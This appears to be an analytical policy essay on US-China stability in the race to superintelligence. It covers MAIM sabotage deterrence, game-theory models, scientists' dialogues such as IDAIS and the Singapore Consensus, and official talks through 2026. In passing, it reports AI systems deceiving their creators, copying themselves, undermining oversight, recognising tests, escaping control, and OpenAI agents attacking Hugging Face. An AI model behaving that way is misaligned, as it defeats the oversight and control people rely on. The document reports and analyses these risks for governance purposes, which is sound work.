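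Suppose, for illustration, that a country loses 10 if its AI programme ends for any reason and gains 100 if it reaches superintelligence first. Even if sabotage stops 95 per cent of attempts, racing is worth −4.5 on average, which is better than the −10 from halting. But if the rival asks only that the country keep human researchers in charge, and the country loses 2 by doing so, it does better to comply. With these values, sabotage has to work about 93 per cent of the time to deter racing even when the demand is modest, though fear of a wider war would lower that figure.

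Hendrycks and Khoja tie the threat to especially risky methods, not to AI research in general. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a country that raced regardless, because that country would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

The other disputes are about seeing the danger in time, identifying the saboteur and avoiding a war. Among the critics Hendrycks and Khoja cite, Jason Ross Arnold points out that governments cannot observe each other's progress well and that a sudden advance might catch them off guard. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, that governments could set an earlier limit if necessary, and that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence.

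They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI systems a little at a time while its data centre probably looks much the same from outside. To detect the change, a foreign government would need a source inside the company or the kind of access Anthropic has promised to outside evaluators.

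Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that a country might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters a country regardless of who the saboteur is. Their reply works if the aim is only to make racing unrewarding. It fits less well with their proposal that governments use small acts of sabotage to show growing alarm, since engineers who blame a failed training run on faulty equipment will not recognize it as a warning.

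Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not find the larger threats credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and he thinks neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He repeats the earlier commentary's warning that each side would study the other with near-paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such a conflict is possible but blame it on the race. They think governments would be less likely to overreact if they had agreed in advance on a sequence of responses.

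MAIM also has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which by Schelling's reasoning reassured both sides because it could survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a country that protects its AI projects appears to be preparing to dominate. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are applying the standards of retaliation to a threat that does not depend on retaliation.

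Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) explain how it might stop a race to superintelligence, but not what would stop a government from sabotaging a rival's ordinary AI projects to get ahead. If one country wrecks the other's data centres while its own keep running, it gains from striking first, which strategic stability is supposed to prevent. Only the fear of retaliation would restrain it, so it still matters whether the victim can identify the attacker and retaliate. The ABM Treaty also left American and Soviet cities exposed, but each side's protected missiles made attacking them too dangerous.

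A Chinese official would have further reasons to doubt that MAIM served both countries. The 2025 strategy also says the United States should make sure others do not reach superintelligence first. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. An official who did not fear such a defeat, which MAIM is meant to prevent, would see MAIM mainly as a threat to Chinese data centres.

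### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The MAIM proposal would use sabotage to make racing unattractive. Three months earlier, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a well-informed government should already find it unattractive. Calls for the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument.

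They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If winning would give a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed rival may attack the project before it succeeds. An advantage that large would probably require very fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled it would also have power over the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because spies could steal the results unless security were very tight, and a rival that could not see inside the project might attack it.

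Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs and lists country A's first.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

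Many supporters of a race think in terms of a prisoner's dilemma. The next table changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to an illustrative 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although they could have had 10. A promise from B doesn't help, because A would want to race even if it believed the promise.

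The race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma if the competitors believe the winner would probably keep control of the system, avoid an attack and remain well ahead. It is a trust dilemma if they believe winning would probably bring a war, an uncontrollable system or the collapse of the winner's own political order. The threat to the political order may deter leaders less than Katzke and Futerman suppose, because a leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power.

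They also claim that verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation". Their numbers support this, since A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B is holding back too. But they rate being left behind as only slightly worse than a race. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, A would need to be about 58 per cent sure that B is holding back.

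An example in the same paper is even more demanding. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. It considers either outcome a catastrophe, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war, and including it would make the United States more willing to wait.

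Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived both games from one model in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI, and one of them is certain to reach it. The winner receives *A* and the other a smaller benefit, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country on the normal path has a probability *x*, below one half, of winning against one that accelerates.

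Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. The payoffs also imply that a country should stay on the normal path only if its confidence that the rival is doing so exceeds the gain divided by *c*. With illustrative values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and one fifth for *x*, the gain is 24.

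| Shared cost of acceleration | Resulting game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40 | Coordination game | More than 60% |
| 120 | Coordination game | More than 20% |

Safety research could therefore make an agreement easier by persuading both governments that *c* is large, or harder by reducing the danger. Abraham and colleagues emphasise that each government must also know that the other shares its view of the risk, and be able to check what the other is doing.

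They also let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then survive even when the prize is larger than the danger, provided the normal path yields more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period. This suggests an agreement would be easier to keep while both sides thought AGI was some way off. The model is symmetrical and gives both countries the same information and the same estimate of the danger, the condition that AI experts have found hardest to meet.

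### Doubts about borrowing from arms control

A prior question is whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence at all. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains different answers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, because nobody could test either one realistically and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

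If Fearon is right, submarines and other survivable nuclear forces already offer much of the protection that MAIM lacks, because even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to acquire a weapon that could disarm it.

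The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close the others are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks racing makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. The early arms controllers argued about numbers of weapons, but they mostly agreed that leaders needed more time to decide in a crisis. A theory of AI stability would give officials little guidance if it left open whether to speed up or slow down.

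The editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control treaties are a poor fit for AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" because military and civilian systems often do the same things and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading governments and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

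Katzke and Futerman used the same two scholars' earlier work to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agreed that a treaty on all AI would fail, but thought one on superintelligence could succeed, because its development would need exceptionally large data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. They acknowledged that this could change if companies learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power. The disagreement is partly about what a treaty would cover. Their version would work only if a superintelligence project could be distinguished from the next commercial model.

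*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Fujimoto and Benz concede several of these, such as the leading role of private companies in AI. Critics add that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

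Hatz still defends the comparison as a source of concepts and warnings, even where it offers no treaty to copy. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In Hatz's account, Benjamin Boudreaux and his RAND colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that wider agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons came only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means.

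The review's objections are strongest against copying institutions. They are weaker against Schelling's practice of asking how one's own precautions look to an opponent, which can be done for any weapon. His conclusions are harder to apply to AI because he could assume that a protected missile was less threatening than an exposed one.

### Surviving an attack

Several RAND researchers have since proposed stability through resilience. In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather as much intelligence as possible about them, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. They would also hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure.

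His case rests on the belief that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country could seize control of the world. The immediate danger would then be a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or a model that escaped control. He accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change this. Two parts of his plan also conflict, because when a country hides its data centres, its rival has more trouble gathering the intelligence that is supposed to reassure it.

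*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Wohlstetter wanted American bombers to be able to ride out a nuclear attack, that is, to absorb it before responding. The AGI strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare the United States to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow progress towards it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds a competitive reason for the same preparations, since the country with fewer accidents and less disruption may gain more from AI in the long run.

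These plans come closer than MAIM to providing a counterpart to the protected submarine. But a submarine threatened the Soviet Union only if the Soviet Union attacked, whereas a well-protected data centre can keep building the system its rival fears. Protection would reassure a government that mainly feared losing its own AI industry, but alarm one that feared what the other side was about to create. The United States would therefore have to judge how suddenly superintelligence might arrive before choosing between resilience and MAIM's mutual exposure, and AI experts disagree about that. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the strategic debate as polarised and suggests that experts work on security arrangements stable enough for competing countries to build something more lasting.

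## Exchanges between Chinese and Western AI researchers

Chinese and Western AI researchers have held regular talks about catastrophic risks since October 2023. Their main series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares this track-two dialogue to the Pugwash conferences. Four scientists started IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

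### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation that gave it legal and financial support. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank that Gardels co-founded, helped host the third meeting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the fourth. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists these partners but no donors, so an outsider cannot judge whether any funder has a stake in the talks' conclusions.

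Most participants are senior scientists, and a few are lawyers, policy scholars or former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, signed the second, third and fourth statements, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the third. Few company employees have signed. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI or Google.

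| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that no developer may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and global research funds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety checks, red lines that other countries can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
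| London, 2026 | A declaration on the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI |

The Beijing statement proposed banning the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. It did not settle how anyone would know that a system was about to cross one of these lines. The Venice statement tried to fill the gap with a procedure:

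1. Scientists agree on early-warning levels of ability that suggest a model is approaching a red line.
2. Developers test their models, and those below the warning levels need only limited checks.
3. For a model above them, the developer gives its government a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the chance of harm is low.
4. The government may require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.
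5. Monitoring continues after release, and an international body works to make national rules compatible.

That body could eventually make market access depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted independent safety research to grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Philanthropists gave the field $110–130 million in 2025, which would meet that target only if the whole world spent less than $400 million on AI research and development. Single companies spend far more than that.

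The Shanghai statement moved from possible dangers to observed ones. Its signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The IDAIS series had held its fifth meeting by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

The Chinese and Western signatories agree with each other on much more than the American experts who disputed Amodei's proposals for pacing AI in late 2026 did. Step 4 would give governments a power that some of those Americans thought too weak and others too strong. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and people who doubt that AI could escape control have little reason to attend. The statements show that some eminent scientists in both countries share a policy aim, but not how common that aim is in either country.

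### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together a broader group in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the resulting document, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *The Singapore Consensus* describes its purpose as finding areas of technical research that experts broadly agreed were valuable. The contributors grouped these areas under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

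A second meeting in May 2026 produced an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote it with a third lead author, Oskar Galeev of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group took part alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all in a personal capacity.

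The new version adds a fourth group of priorities, on helping society withstand accidents and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It treats three problems as especially urgent. The first is criminal misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third is how to test and control systems that recognise when they are being tested or undermine oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

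The contributors call their work "not a policy document" and mostly keep to that. For example, they recommend research on removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models but do not say when a company should keep a model closed. Companies and governments disagree on that question, and many leading Chinese developers release their models openly.

Eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee, including Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Largely the same people lead both efforts, but the demands on governments appear only in the smaller one, IDAIS. By Haas's criteria, the Singapore group shares a list of problems and some idea of how to test answers, but not a common policy aim. In that respect it resembles the 1960 *Daedalus* issue on arms control.

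### Who hears the Chinese scientists

Aleksandr Shchukin's attendance in Moscow in 1967 mattered because he later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. Several Chinese participants in the AI dialogues also have government ties. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has signed three IDAIS statements, chaired an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

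That academy had already published voluntary safety commitments, which several leading Chinese developers signed, before Wei and Hu signed an IDAIS statement. The commitments show that the academy has influence over Chinese companies, but the dialogues may not have prompted the academy to publish them.

IDAIS says that its participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai says that Geoffrey Hinton privately discussed safety with officials. Both organisations help run such exchanges and have an interest in their success, as Pugwash did when it claimed credit for Gromyko's 1962 proposal. Nobody has published a Chinese account comparable to Timerbaev's memoir of the Soviet foreign ministry.

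The clearest case of expert access is Zheng Nanning, who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. He briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned at the World AI Conference that AI which improves itself could escape human control. IDAIS was promoting the same view, but he may have reached it independently.

### What Chinese official texts say

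Xi Jinping used similar language in his speech to the July 2026 conference, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) repeated the second phrase. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, calls the speech Xi's first known mention of the danger of losing control of AI.

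The same contributor doubts that Xi meant the same thing by human control as Western safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, described it more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A government could pursue that aim by limiting what officials or soldiers delegate to computers, without asking whether a model might deceive its developers.

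Translation adds to the difficulty, as it did with *kontrol*. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI safety" in the Chinese version of an IDAIS statement also means "AI security". That can include censorship, protection from foreign hackers and the stability of the state. The English version of the chair's statement is about "security risks".

Some official wording is closer to the scientists'. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that warned of future systems copying themselves, acquiring resources and trying to take control from people. The list is much like the red lines, but the committee could have drawn directly on the work of Western researchers, who had been writing about the same behaviour for years. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good",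 meaning that countries should pay for it together. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Geopolitechs reproduces, uses a similar phrase to make a different point. It calls AI itself a potential "international public good", which is an argument for spreading the technology.

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of China's AI safety institute suggests that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take a different form in each. This fits the Soviet case, where officials accepted limits on missile defence while the General Staff kept planning to fight a war. Two sides using the same phrase is therefore weak evidence that they share a belief.

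Ideas also travel from China to the West, though most of the evidence concerns research rather than policy. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and others at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves without human help, and said this crossed a red line. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement and contributed to the second Singapore Consensus, whose companion report also draws on Chinese rules for AI agents. No American official is known to have changed a policy because of what a Chinese researcher told them. In 1967, by contrast, the American scientists came to accept the Soviet condition that talks should cover offensive weapons.

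### What rivals can safely share

Some American critics worry more about what Chinese officials might learn from these exchanges than about whether those officials are listening. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

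They compare these risks across four kinds of safety research. Verification is checking whether a claim about an AI system or a data centre is true. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the shared software and computing power that researchers use. Evaluations measure what a system can do. The table gives their reasoning for the first three.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure |
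|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI everywhere | Unlikely, since it confirms known facts | Very low, since it records existing practice | Possible, since the tools have many uses |
| A rival catches up | Low if it covers only facts that both sides already know | Very low | Limited, since both sides would see what the other does with it |
| Secrets leak | The main risk, since inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Low if the rules stay general | Possible if it builds on national systems |
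| Deliberate harm | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance | A country may bend the rules in its own favour | Tampering, or misuse of computing power |

The difference between evaluation and verification explains most of their preference. To find out what data a company used to train a model, an evaluator tries to discover the data and may learn something the company wanted to hide. A verifier tests only whether the company's claim about its data is true. Evaluations of whether a model can help make biological weapons are more sensitive still, because the testers need to know which information would be dangerous.

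Verification is also what governments most need for an agreement. If experts from both countries develop a method together, each government has more reason to trust the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the experts publish their designs and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Protocols are less technical, so governments could start on them sooner, perhaps with a common definition of an AI incident.

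These conclusions have limits. Methods for checking how much computing power a company has used are at an early stage, and methods for proving mathematically that a system meets a specification do not yet work for large language models. The paper weighs risks but leaves the size of the benefits for others to study. Its authors also have a stake in cooperation. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, and co-authors Bengio and Oxford's Robert Trager have signed IDAIS statements. Their advice is still cautious, since they rank joint evaluations, which friendly governments' safety institutes often conduct, among the harder things for rivals to share.

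### The governments' dialogue

Official talks have lagged behind those between scientists. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Government experts from the two countries met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 officials discussed AI again during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's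 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that Xi had accepted the term. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Safety researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that do not yet exist. An American official who promises to limit what "super intelligence" may do could therefore mean a present-day targeting program.

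The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963. The Venice statement had asked for incident reporting between countries two years before the channel was created, but this does not establish that the scientists brought the channel about. The attack on Hugging Face in July had just given both governments an obvious reason to want one. A government that reports losing control of a model is admitting weakness, so its warning might be easier to believe than a denial sent over the hotline, but it may also be slow to send the warning.

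Before the next meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims he gave: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The accounts of the result differ:

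- Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried his remarks.
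- Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted moderate regulation, in remarks quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the meeting included the military agreement. These reports describe what the leaders told each other and do not mention a separate session of officials or scientists, so it is unclear whether the dialogue formally met by its deadline.

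Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI unless the two governments define which decisions people must make. The agreement also covers only military use, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, or to a company that let an AI design its successor.

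### Leaks and cover

Safety research has sometimes helped make AI more powerful, so the fear of leaks is reasonable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and which also improves the model's performance. Bessent says that Chinese models are dangerous and that America's best defence is to stay ahead, so he would count such an improvement in China as a loss.

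A sceptic can also object to particular participants. In January 2025, ten months after Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, the American government restricted exports to the company, saying that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. But the IDAIS statements and the Singapore Consensus are public, and a competitor would learn little from them that isn't in published papers. The danger is in private conversations and joint projects, where the choice of subject matters most.

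The charge that the talks are cover is harder to answer. Many Chinese participants work for institutions that the state funds or supervises, and they cannot easily contradict it in public. Beijing loses nothing by praising red lines that no foreigner can check, and a reputation for responsibility may help it argue against American export controls. American officials are open to a similar charge. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins".

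The governments' priorities also differ from the experts'. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation before one international meeting in 2026 in which only governments gave top priority to building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a working-level official, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty.

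Soviet history gives another reason to expect little from these exchanges for now. Moscow agreed to negotiate about missiles only when its force had nearly caught up with America's, and Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making advanced chips. A Chinese official who believed the scientists' warnings might still refuse a limit that kept China in second place.

A government can show that it is not using talks as cover by giving up some secrecy. The Soviet Union did this in 1986, when it admitted American seismologists. Two years later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, the American and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced anything comparable for an AI data centre.
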